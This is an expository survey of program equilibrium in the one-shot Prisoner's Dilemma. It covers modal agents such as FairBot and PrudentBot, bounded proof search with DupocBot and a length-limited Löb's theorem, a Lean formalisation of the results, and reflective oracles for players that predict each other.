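Barasz and colleagues consider it a defect that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. They argue that people who see this as a virtue are imagining CooperateBot as a person. Their counterexample is a cold. You would rather stay at home than infect anybody. The virus's "choice" is whether to mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak. Viruses almost never do this, whatever their hosts do. With suitable payoffs, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, and cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting your friends, which nobody feels obliged to do.

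The example shows that rationality can't always require you to cooperate with whatever cooperates with you. It doesn't settle how to treat a person who submits CooperateBot out of trust. If you care about that person's welfare, the payoffs should already include your concern, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues make this point about anyone who cares about viruses. They add that it might make sense to negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. They base the distinction on whether the opponent's move depends on a prediction of yours.

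One practical argument against PrudentBot is that other programs may punish it for exploiting CooperateBot. A third program might cooperate only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. This program and FairBot would both cooperate and get 2 each, while this program and PrudentBot would both defect and get 1 each. PrudentBot gets 1 more than FairBot against CooperateBot and 1 less against the third program, so which is better depends on which opponents are more common.

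### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot consider only what they can prove about their opponent's actions. Barasz and colleagues call programs of this type modal agents. Write $X(Z)$ for "$X$ cooperates with $Z$". A modal agent $X$ follows a rule of the form

$$X(Z) \leftrightarrow \varphi\big(Z(X),\, Z(Y_1),\, \dots,\, Z(Y_n)\big) \quad \text{for every opponent } Z,$$

where $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ are simpler modal agents. The formula $\varphi$ may use "and", "or", "not" and the box, but each statement about $Z$'s actions must be inside a box. So the agent can respond to what is provable about $Z$, but not directly to what $Z$ does. An agent that consults no third parties has rank 0, and in general an agent's rank must be higher than that of every agent it consults. The rules for four familiar programs are:

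- **CooperateBot:** $\top$ (always true)
- **DefectBot:** $\bot$ (always false)
- **FairBot:** $\Box Z(\text{FairBot})$
- **PrudentBot:** $\Box Z(\text{PrudentBot}) \wedge \Box\big(\neg\Box\bot \to \neg Z(\text{DefectBot})\big)$

The second half of PrudentBot's rule expresses provability in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from PA's consistency.

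These formulas belong to Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL, which adds the box to ordinary propositional logic. *A primer on provability logic* sets out the facts that make GL useful here. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. When two modal agents meet, each agent's rule refers to the other's action. These circular definitions always have a solution, and it is unique up to provable equivalence, which rules out both defects of coherent outcomes. A computer can also find the solution. Deciding whether GL proves a large formula can take very long, but two members of the group wrote a Haskell program fast enough to check the examples in the paper.

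### Computing a match by levels

We can work out small matches by hand if we evaluate the formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, $\Box\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed statement is true there, even $\Box\bot$. Logicians call these levels a Kripke frame, and each level a possible world. Level 0 is an imaginary world in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1 PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and at each further level one more system is consistent.

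As the level rises, a boxed statement can change from true to false but never back, because once the statement inside the box fails at one level, the boxed statement is false at every higher level. A match between two modal agents involves only finitely many boxes, so both actions eventually stop changing, and these final actions are the ones the agents actually take. PA proves a statement about the match if it is true at every level, and PA+1 proves it if it is true at every level from 1 upwards.

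When FairBot plays its copy, it cooperates at a given level if the copy cooperates at all lower levels. Both cooperate at level 0, where there are no lower levels to check, so they also cooperate at level 1 and every level after that. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at level 0 but defects from level 1 onwards, because DefectBot defects at level 0. The match therefore ends in mutual defection. PA+1 can prove this but PA can't, because FairBot cooperates at level 0.

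PrudentBot cooperates at a given level if two conditions hold:

1. At all lower levels, the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. At all lower levels except level 0, the opponent defects against DefectBot.

FairBot always satisfies the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot only at level 0. The first condition then works as it does for two FairBots. PrudentBot and FairBot both cooperate at level 0, so they both cooperate at level 1 and at every higher level.

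CooperateBot always satisfies the first condition but violates the second at level 1, where it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot still cooperates with CooperateBot at levels 0 and 1, because the second condition ignores level 0, the only level below 1. From level 2 on, PrudentBot must take level 1 into account, so it defects.

| Action | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
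| FairBot with its copy | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot with DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot with PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot with FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot with its copy | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot with CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot that uses PA for both checks, with FairBot | C | D | D | D |

In the last row, the second condition must also hold at level 0. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at that level, so the altered PrudentBot defects from level 1 onwards. FairBot therefore defects from level 2 onwards, and the match ends in mutual defection.

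### Behaviour, and the need for a third party

Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent. They prove that a modal agent always treats two equivalent programs alike. Extra spaces, a different programming language or a rearranged formula in an opponent's code therefore can't affect whether a modal agent cooperates with it. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it cooperates with its exact copy but defects against an equivalent program with different text.

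PrudentBot's rule refers to a third party, DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues found, to their surprise, that no modal agent without such a reference (one of rank 0) can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot.

To prove this, suppose $X$ is a modal agent of rank 0 and FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate, so PA proves that $X$ cooperates with FairBot. By rule 1, PA also proves that this proof exists, and hence that FairBot cooperates with $X$. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with $X$ too. Because $X$ has rank 0, its move depends only on what is provable about the opponent's move against $X$, and FairBot and CooperateBot are the same in this respect. Since $X$ cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. A program can distinguish the two only by considering how they play against a third program.

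### Why there is no best modal agent

No program is best overall, because some opponents reward one exact program text. Modal agents can't respond to exact texts, so this argument doesn't rule out a best modal agent, but Barasz and colleagues give three reasons why finding one is difficult.

TrollBot is a modal agent that cooperates with you if PA proves that you cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, even though both are far more sensible. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent can do at least as well as all the others against every opponent, unless we exclude opponents like these.

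JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same test, so the two programs make the same move against every opponent. But FairBot is unexploitable and JustBot isn't. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text defects against JustBot while JustBot cooperates. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents must treat JustBot and FairBot alike. So we can't use results against modal agents alone to distinguish a safe program from one that a simple text comparison can exploit.

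The third obstacle is that every modal agent has limited foresight. WaitFairBot is a family of programs, one for each whole number $K$. At levels 0 to $K$, WaitFairBot defects against everyone. From level $K+1$ onwards, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every lower level from $K$ upwards. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once $K$ is large enough. They left out the proof because it was too long, but the main idea can be seen from the levels. An agent that defects against DefectBot does so at every level from some point on. If $K$ is beyond that point, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot at level $K$, because WaitFairBot has acted just like DefectBot up to then, and so WaitFairBot never begins to cooperate. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot from level 1, so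 it fails when $K = 1$.

A stronger proof system can handle any particular value of $K$, but there is always a larger $K$, just as J. V. Howard's simulating programs could always meet a faster machine.

Barasz and colleagues leave open whether there is a useful definition of a best program. They think PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents it is likely to meet, which either ignore predictions, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, or use them sensibly, like FairBot. They don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, but they had no formal way to express this judgement about which opponents are likely.

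### What the results imply for rational players

Barasz and colleagues ask whether sufficiently intelligent and rational players will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They claim that cooperation by proof is possible, but not that it is practical. The players in their model exchange source code with perfect reliability, which is rare even among artificial agents, and the computations may be far too long to carry out, even with a limit on proof length. Barasz and colleagues see only a slight resemblance between modal agents and humans who are good at reading each other. They suggest that governments and companies may be closer, but don't think the theorems apply to these institutions in any straightforward way.

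The theorems also don't help players who rank the good outcomes differently, as in the coordination game. Versions of FairBot for other games would reach an agreed outcome by proof, but somebody would first have to choose it. Barasz and colleagues left this problem open, along with the cases of three or more players and of programs that reason with probabilities instead of proofs.

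## Proof search with a length limit, 2016 to 2026

FairBot isn't a usable program, because its search for a proof may never end. Against DefectBot, for example, it would check longer and longer candidate proofs forever without choosing an action. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", stops searching at a fixed proof length.

```
DupocBot(k)(opponent's source code):
    if some proof of at most k characters shows that
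       "the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)":
        return C
    otherwise:
        return D
```

The number $k$ is the proof budget. DupocBot always halts, because only finitely many texts have at most $k$ characters. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that two copies cooperate with each other if $k$ is large enough. This outcome is harder to see because, as with two FairBots, each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. When Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the copies would do, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and both would defect.

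### Löb's theorem with lengths

The argument for two FairBots uses Löb's theorem, which takes no account of how long proofs are. Critch's version does. Write $\Box_k\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters". He makes four assumptions about the programs' proof system, $S$:

- $S$ can represent every computable function, as PA can.
- $S$ can write the number $k$ in about $\log k$ characters, as binary notation does.
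- $S$ allows abbreviations within a proof.
- $S$ can check its own proofs at a limited cost. If $\varphi$ has a proof of $\ell$ characters, then some proof of at most $\mathcal{E}(\ell)$ characters establishes that fact.

Critch expected $\mathcal{E}(\ell)$ to be proportional to $\ell$ in practical systems, and Critch and colleagues later made this an assumption. The theorem then takes a simple form. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, and suppose that

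$$S \text{ proves: for all } k,\ \Box_k\, p(k) \to p(k).$$

Then there is a threshold $\hat{k}$ such that $S$ proves $p(k)$ for all $k > \hat{k}$. In the general form, the limit on the box can be any computable function of $k$ that grows faster than $\mathcal{E}(c \log k)$ for every constant $c$.

Let $p(k)$ be the statement that DupocBot($k$) cooperates with its copy. If $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, DupocBot($k$) finds it and cooperates. $S$ can prove this implication from the source code, so the theorem's assumption holds, and both copies cooperate for every $k$ above the threshold. Neither player can gain by switching to another program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

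The theorem's proof follows that of Löb's theorem, with a count of the characters at each step. Suppose checking a proof of $\ell$ characters takes $c\ell$ characters.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a statement $\psi(k)$ that $S$ proves equivalent to $\Box_{\sqrt{k}}\,\psi(k) \to p(k)$.
2. Suppose $\psi(k)$ has a proof of at most $\sqrt{k}$ characters. Another proof, of at most $c\sqrt{k}$ characters, then establishes that the first one exists.
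3. By step 1, these two proofs together yield a proof of $p(k)$. Its length is about $(1+c)\sqrt{k}$ plus a multiple of $\log k$, which is less than $k$ when $k$ is large.
4. So $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, and by the theorem's assumption $p(k)$ is true. Steps 2 to 4 therefore establish $\Box_{\sqrt{k}}\,\psi(k) \to p(k)$, which is equivalent to $\psi(k)$.
5. The argument so far is a single proof that covers every large $k$, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular $k$ adds only about $\log k$ characters, to write out the number. The total is less than $\sqrt{k}$ when $k$ is large, so $\Box_{\sqrt{k}}\,\psi(k)$ is true.
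6. Steps 4 and 5 give $p(k)$.

### How large the budget must be

Critch's theorem gives no value for the threshold, which depends on $c$ and on the length of the fixed proof in step 5. Both of these depend on the details of the proof system. Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two particular programs, then tabulating the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

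Duclaux and colleagues proved the assumption about checking proofs for a specific proof system, though with a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in $\ell$. The argument still works if $(\log_2 k)^2$ replaces $\sqrt{k}$, because any power of $\log k$ is smaller than $k$ once $k$ is large enough. But raising $(\log_2 k)^2$ to the 16th power gives $(\log_2 k)^{32}$, which drops below $k$ only when $k$ exceeds $2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits. The true threshold may be far lower, since the degree-16 bound is crude.

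Even a small length limit leaves too many texts for a program to try in order. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are $10^{2000}$ texts of 1,000 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DupocBots with a well-guided search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and ask how much the two programs could differ before this stopped working.

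Critch extends the result to any two programs, in principle very different ones, that each cooperate whenever a short enough proof shows that the opponent does. "Short enough" means at most $k + G(\ell)$ characters, where $\ell$ is the length of the opponent's source code and $G$ is an extra allowance. If the work of checking a proof is proportional to its length, it is enough for $G(\ell)$ to grow faster than $\ell$. Two such programs cooperate whenever both their values of $k$ are above some threshold, even if one value is vastly larger than the other. The allowance matters in that case because writing down the larger $k$ could take more characters than the smaller $k$ permits.

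### Payor's lemma

The statement $\psi$ makes the proof work but has no obvious meaning for the players. Critch and colleagues found this unsatisfying and asked whether someone could prove Löb's theorem without it, perhaps with a proof that refers to itself as a whole. In 2023 Critch proposed an alternative based on a lemma due to James Payor, which needs no self-referential statement. Let $E$ be "both players cooperate". The lemma is that if PA proves $\Box(\Box E \to E) \to E$, then PA proves $E$. With that assumption and the rules for the box from the previous section, PA proves each of these lines:

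1. $E \to (\Box E \to E)$, which holds for any statement $E$.
2. $\Box E \to \Box(\Box E \to E)$, from line 1 by rules 1 and 2.
3. $\Box E \to E$, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. $\Box(\Box E \to E)$, from line 3 by rule 1.
5. $E$, from line 4 and the assumption.

To use the lemma, the players need a different program, one that looks for a proof of $\Box E \to E$ ("if mutual cooperation is provable, it will happen") and cooperates if it finds one. If both players submit such a program, the lemma's assumption follows directly from their source code, and both cooperate. For two FairBots, deriving the same assumption would take Löb's theorem itself, so the lemma doesn't answer the question Critch and colleagues asked. It also ignores proof length, so a program with a proof budget would need a version of the lemma that counts characters.

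### Three relatives of DupocBot

Critch and colleagues studied DupocBot alongside three other programs with proof budgets.

| Program | Statement it tries to prove | If it finds a proof | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | The opponent cooperates | C | D |
| **CupodBot** | The opponent defects | D | C |
| **CIMCIC** | If I cooperate, the opponent cooperates | C | D |
| **DIMCID** | If I cooperate, the opponent defects | D | C |

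CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent defects, and cooperates if it finds none. If the limit is 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof is that short. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough to prove that DefectBot defects, so CupodBot defects too.

Two CupodBots with large budgets both defect, even though CupodBot seems nicer than DupocBot. CupodBot never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent will defect, whereas DupocBot only protects itself from exploitation. A short proof that two CupodBots defect would make them defect, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies just as it does to two DupocBots, with the opposite result.

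Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for institutions. Two companies may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they then open their records to each other, each may come to expect the other to defect, and so defect itself. Before opening its records, a company should therefore adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other side will. Two companies with this policy could sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, and the prediction would come true because both had read it. The lesson is only an analogy, since the theorems are about programs that search for formal proofs.

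CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove, within its budget, that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other when their budgets are large enough. A proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines to prove the conditional statement each is looking for, so the prediction of mutual cooperation is again self-fulfilling. CIMCIC and DupocBot cooperate with each other for the same reason. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate if it does.

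Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot or DIMCID, or when CupodBot meets CIMCIC. No outcome is obviously self-fulfilling in these matches. They conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates.

### Exchanging the two actions

Critch and colleagues saw a gap in the natural argument for this conjecture. The argument is that swapping the letters C and D in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's, so by symmetry the two should take opposite actions, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. The gap is that the swap changes the programs but not the proof checker that both use.

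Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap with a proof system that adds two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. They also encoded the programs so that this exchange turns the name of DupocBot($k$) into the name of CupodBot($k$), and vice versa.

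1. DupocBot($k$) looks for a proof that CupodBot($k$) cooperates with it. CupodBot($k$) looks for a proof that DupocBot($k$) defects against it.
2. Exchanging the actions turns each of these statements into the other. So either both have a proof of at most $k$ characters or neither does.
3. If both have one, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. But DupocBot has then found a proof of a false statement, which is impossible because the system proves only true ones.
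4. So neither search succeeds. DupocBot falls back on defecting and CupodBot on cooperating.

The argument works for every budget. DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0, even though CupodBot cooperates, which is what DupocBot tried to prove. DupocBot therefore cooperates with a cooperating program only if it can prove within its budget that the program will cooperate. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it rewards programs that others can easily analyse.

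The result holds for this particular proof system. If a system wrote C as 0 and D as 1, exchanging the symbols could turn a valid proof into an invalid one, and step 2 would fail.

### Why DIMCID always defects

DIMCID is meant to defect only against opponents that would exploit it. Critch and colleagues gave its match with CooperateBot as an easy example of mutual cooperation. CooperateBot never defects, so the statement "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" looks false.

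Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against CooperateBot, and against every other program, once its budget is large enough. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the statement that DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to "I defect, or the opponent defects". A proof that DIMCID defects can be turned into a proof of this statement with a few extra characters, and DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of the statement. So if there is a short enough proof that DIMCID defects, it does defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects for every large enough $k$, whatever the opponent does.

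CIMCIC doesn't have the mirror-image problem of always cooperating. A proof that CIMCIC defects would also make its "if" statement true, but CIMCIC would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so no such proof can exist within its budget.

DupocBot and CIMCIC are unexploitable, so both defect against DIMCID. The four programs have the following outcomes when their budgets are large and equal, with the row program's action listed first.

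| | DupocBot | CupodBot | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| **CupodBot** | C, D | D, D | Undecided | D, D |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | Undecided | C, C | D, D |
| **DIMCID** | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |

### Proofs checked by a computer

A mistake in an example labelled easy suggests that these arguments are hard to check by hand. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language for mathematics whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. They settled the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's pairing with its own copy.

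The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of the lines are used to prove that the system can check its own proofs with limited resources, a result that Critch had assumed.

You don't have to trust the AI agents to trust the proofs, because the kernel rejects any invalid step. But the kernel doesn't check whether a definition captures its intended meaning. If the definition of proof length were wrong, for example, every proof could be valid and the theorems could still be about the wrong thing. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that a sceptical reader should check, including those of the proof system, proof length and how a program runs. They also rely on an existing Lean library of mathematical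 logic.

### The nine undecided pairs

All nine remaining pairs involve DupocBot or CIMCIC. In each, a program may need a short proof that some other search fails. A simple case is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, which defects if it proves that its opponent's text is that of CupodBot($k$), and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot has a different text, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove within $k$ characters that CupodTrollBot cooperates. To do so, it has to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, which means that the false statement "DupocBot's text is that of CupodBot($k$)" has no proof of at most $k$ characters.

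A program called AntiBot shows that it can be impossible to prove, within the same length limit, that a proof search fails. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most $k$ characters that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If there were such a proof, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, but no proof of at most $k$ characters shows that it does.

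The difficulty with the nine pairs concerns consistency. A contradiction lets you prove anything, including the false statement in CupodTrollBot's search. So if DupocBot proves that this statement has no proof of at most $k$ characters, it has almost proved that the system contains no contradiction of about that length. Let $\text{Con}(n)$ be the statement that no proof of at most $n$ characters ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system like this one cannot prove that it contains no contradiction at all, but it can prove $\text{Con}(n)$ for each particular $n$ by checking every text up to that length. Written out in full, that check would be far longer than $n$ characters.

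As far as Duclaux and colleagues are aware, nobody knows whether a proof of about $n$ characters exists, a question they call the bounded consistency problem. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that the proof needs at least $n^\varepsilon$ characters for some $\varepsilon > 0$, which doesn't rule out a length of about $n$.

If no proof that short exists, DupocBot's search fails and it exploits CupodTrollBot. If one exists, the search might succeed, and both would then cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result, with two possible outcomes, for each of the other pairs except CupodBot against CIMCIC, which has three. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate. If only CupodBot finds its proof, both defect. If neither does, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC exploits it. In their experiments on partial transparency, they assume that the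 searches fail, then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

### A bounded PrudentBot

The same problem affects PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with a limited budget exists. They hoped it would drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that uses the budget $k$ for both checks, and worked out the outcomes of its matches with 14 programs, including a copy of itself.

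If no proof of consistency is short enough, this PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs, so it never reaches mutual cooperation, even with DupocBot or its own copy. It does exploit some of the 14, such as CooperateBot and CupodBot. To cooperate with DupocBot, it would have to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that DupocBot's search fails. If PrudentBot's searches succeed, it cooperates with DupocBot, CIMCIC, its own copy and one other program.

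The original PrudentBot avoided this problem by using a stronger proof system, PA+1, for its second check. Duclaux and colleagues note that in the bounded setting, only the budget can be increased. A much larger budget for the second check would let PrudentBot prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, because when a limited search fails, the system can prove that it fails if the proof is allowed to be long enough.

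Programs that fall back from one goal to another face a similar difficulty. Critch and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. A sensible program might cooperate if it can prove that both players will cooperate, otherwise defect if it can prove that both will defect, and otherwise encroach. But it defects only after failing to find a proof of mutual cooperation, so a proof that it will defect must also show that this first search fails. Critch and colleagues left open how to write such a program when proof length is limited.

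## Players that predict each other with probabilities, 2015 to 2025

DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, which gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. Classical game theory makes the simpler assumption that each player forms a belief about what the other will do, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Even this is hard to define for machines, because each player's prediction depends on the other's.

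### The regress in matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices match, Player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Suppose both players are deterministic machines with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If Player 1 is going to play heads, Player 2 can predict this and play tails. But Player 1 can predict that reply, and so should have chosen tails. The same problem arises for every other pair of definite choices, so at least one player must predict wrongly or fail to choose the best reply. If each machine tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

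A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but can't in general predict another machine that has one too.

### An oracle that can answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano propose a different device, the reflective oracle. It takes a fraction $p$ and a machine $M$ that outputs 0 or 1, and answers whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$.

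- If the probability is greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than $p$, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, it may give either answer, and may choose at random.

$M$ may consult the oracle, even about $M$, and this need not lead to a contradiction. Suppose a machine $L$ queries the oracle on whether $L$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x$ were greater than 1/2, $L$ would output 1 with probability less than 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer no, making $x = 0$. If $x$ were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, making $x = 1$. The only consistent value is $x = 1/2$, which the rules permit because $L$ then outputs 1 with probability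 exactly 1/2.

Proving that one oracle can answer every such question consistently is harder, because infinitely many machines may query it about one another. The proof shows that some set of answers remains correct when the machines use it.

1. Assign a number between 0 and 1 to every question (the probability that the oracle answers yes) and to every machine (the probability that it outputs 1).
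2. Revise each machine's number by following the machine for one step. If it tosses a coin or consults the oracle, its new number is the weighted average of the numbers for the states it could reach.
3. Revise each question's number to 1 if the machine's number is above $p$ and to 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
4. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some assignment is a permitted revision of itself. Its numbers for the questions define a reflective oracle.

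The theorem requires the permitted revisions of any assignment to form a convex set, with no gaps, so the oracle must be free to randomise at the threshold. If it could only answer yes or no there, the only permitted values would be 0 and 1.

This proof doesn't give a way to build the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a program that approximates one. The program extends a partial list of answers step by step and backtracks whenever it finds an inconsistency. Its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but someone running the program can't tell how close they are.

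### From prediction to Nash equilibrium

A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 1 and 0. First scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ be the expected payoffs of the two actions. The player writes a machine $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2},$$

which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The player then asks the oracle whether $E$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes.

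In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let Player 1 play heads with probability $p$ and Player 2 with probability $q$. Player 1 expects $q$ from heads and $1-q$ from tails, so Player 1's machine outputs 1 with probability $q$. Player 2's machine outputs 1 with probability $1-p$. If $q$ were above 1/2, Player 1 would always play heads, so Player 2 would always play tails and $q$ would be 0. If $q$ were below 1/2, Player 1 would always play tails, so Player 2 would always play heads and $q$ would be 1. So $q$ is 1/2, and the same reasoning shows that $p$ is 1/2. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to questions about exact ties, not from either player deciding to toss a coin.

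Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In the coordination game, one oracle leads both players to choose A and another leads both to choose B. The choice of oracle therefore determines the equilibrium, and both players need to use the same one. If Player 1 used the oracle that leads to A and Player 2 used the one that leads to B, they would fail to match and get 0. The oracle also can't replace a shared coin, because it randomises independently each time a player consults it.

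In the Prisoner's Dilemma, dividing the payoffs by 3 puts them between 0 and 1. Cooperating then lowers a player's own payoff by 1/3, whatever the opponent does. If action 1 is cooperation, $E$ outputs 1 with probability $(1 - 1/3)/2 = 1/3$, so the player defects. The prediction of the opponent's move doesn't affect this calculation, so both players defect even if they predict each other perfectly.

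This result depends on each player judging an action by what would happen if it took that action while the opponent's program ran as before. Fallenstein and colleagues take this method from causal decision theory, which ranks actions by the consequences they cause. FairBot's opponent, by contrast, can change FairBot's action by submitting a different program.

### Learning to predict

The oracle supplies correct predictions from the start, whereas most players would have to learn to predict correctly. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players can do so in a game they repeat forever. Each player begins with a probability distribution over the other's possible strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule after every round, and always maximises expected discounted payoff. Their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if their beliefs contain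 a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives the other's actual strategy a positive probability, however small.

The grain of truth condition is much harder to satisfy than it sounds, as Leike and colleagues show with an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the players consider only strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any belief about these strategies is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some round onwards. If they also consider tit for tat, a player who has defected may want to try cooperating again, in case the opponent is using tit for tat, but none of the strategies they consider does this. Adding the new best reply changes the players' beliefs, which may change their best replies again.

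The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about which of those strategies opponents are using. The set of all computable strategies doesn't work, because the best reply to a mixture of them is usually not computable. Leike and colleagues solve the problem by giving every player the same reflective oracle and using the set of all strategies that a machine can compute with it. A machine with the oracle can predict opponents from a belief spread over this whole set and compute a best reply, so players are no more powerful than the opponents they are predicting.

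Leike and colleagues thought that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would then apply immediately. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier paper hadn't constructed the necessary set of strategies or proved this claim. They did both in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The players converge to an equilibrium of the repeated game, so patient players might learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

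In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about the future learn to play heads about half the time. This seems to conflict with an impossibility result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. A rational player randomises only if both actions have the same expected payoff. Adding small random amounts to the payoffs almost always breaks such ties, so rational players choose definite actions and either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their model doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the ties exact.

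Players who don't know what game they are playing can fail to learn even with a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, Player 1 repeats "heads, heads, tails" while Player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and Player 2 wins one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but each is nearly certain that any change would lead to a payoff of 0 forever, so neither tries. A player using Thompson sampling avoids this problem by drawing one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acting on it for a while, and then drawing again. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game, if every player does this, the probability that they are playing an approximate equilibrium approaches 1.

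Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle. They speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for players who share a culture.

### Beliefs that change with your own action

In all these models, a player assigns the same probabilities to the opponent's actions whichever action the player is considering. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn dropped this assumption in 2003. According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), he wanted to show that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be rational.

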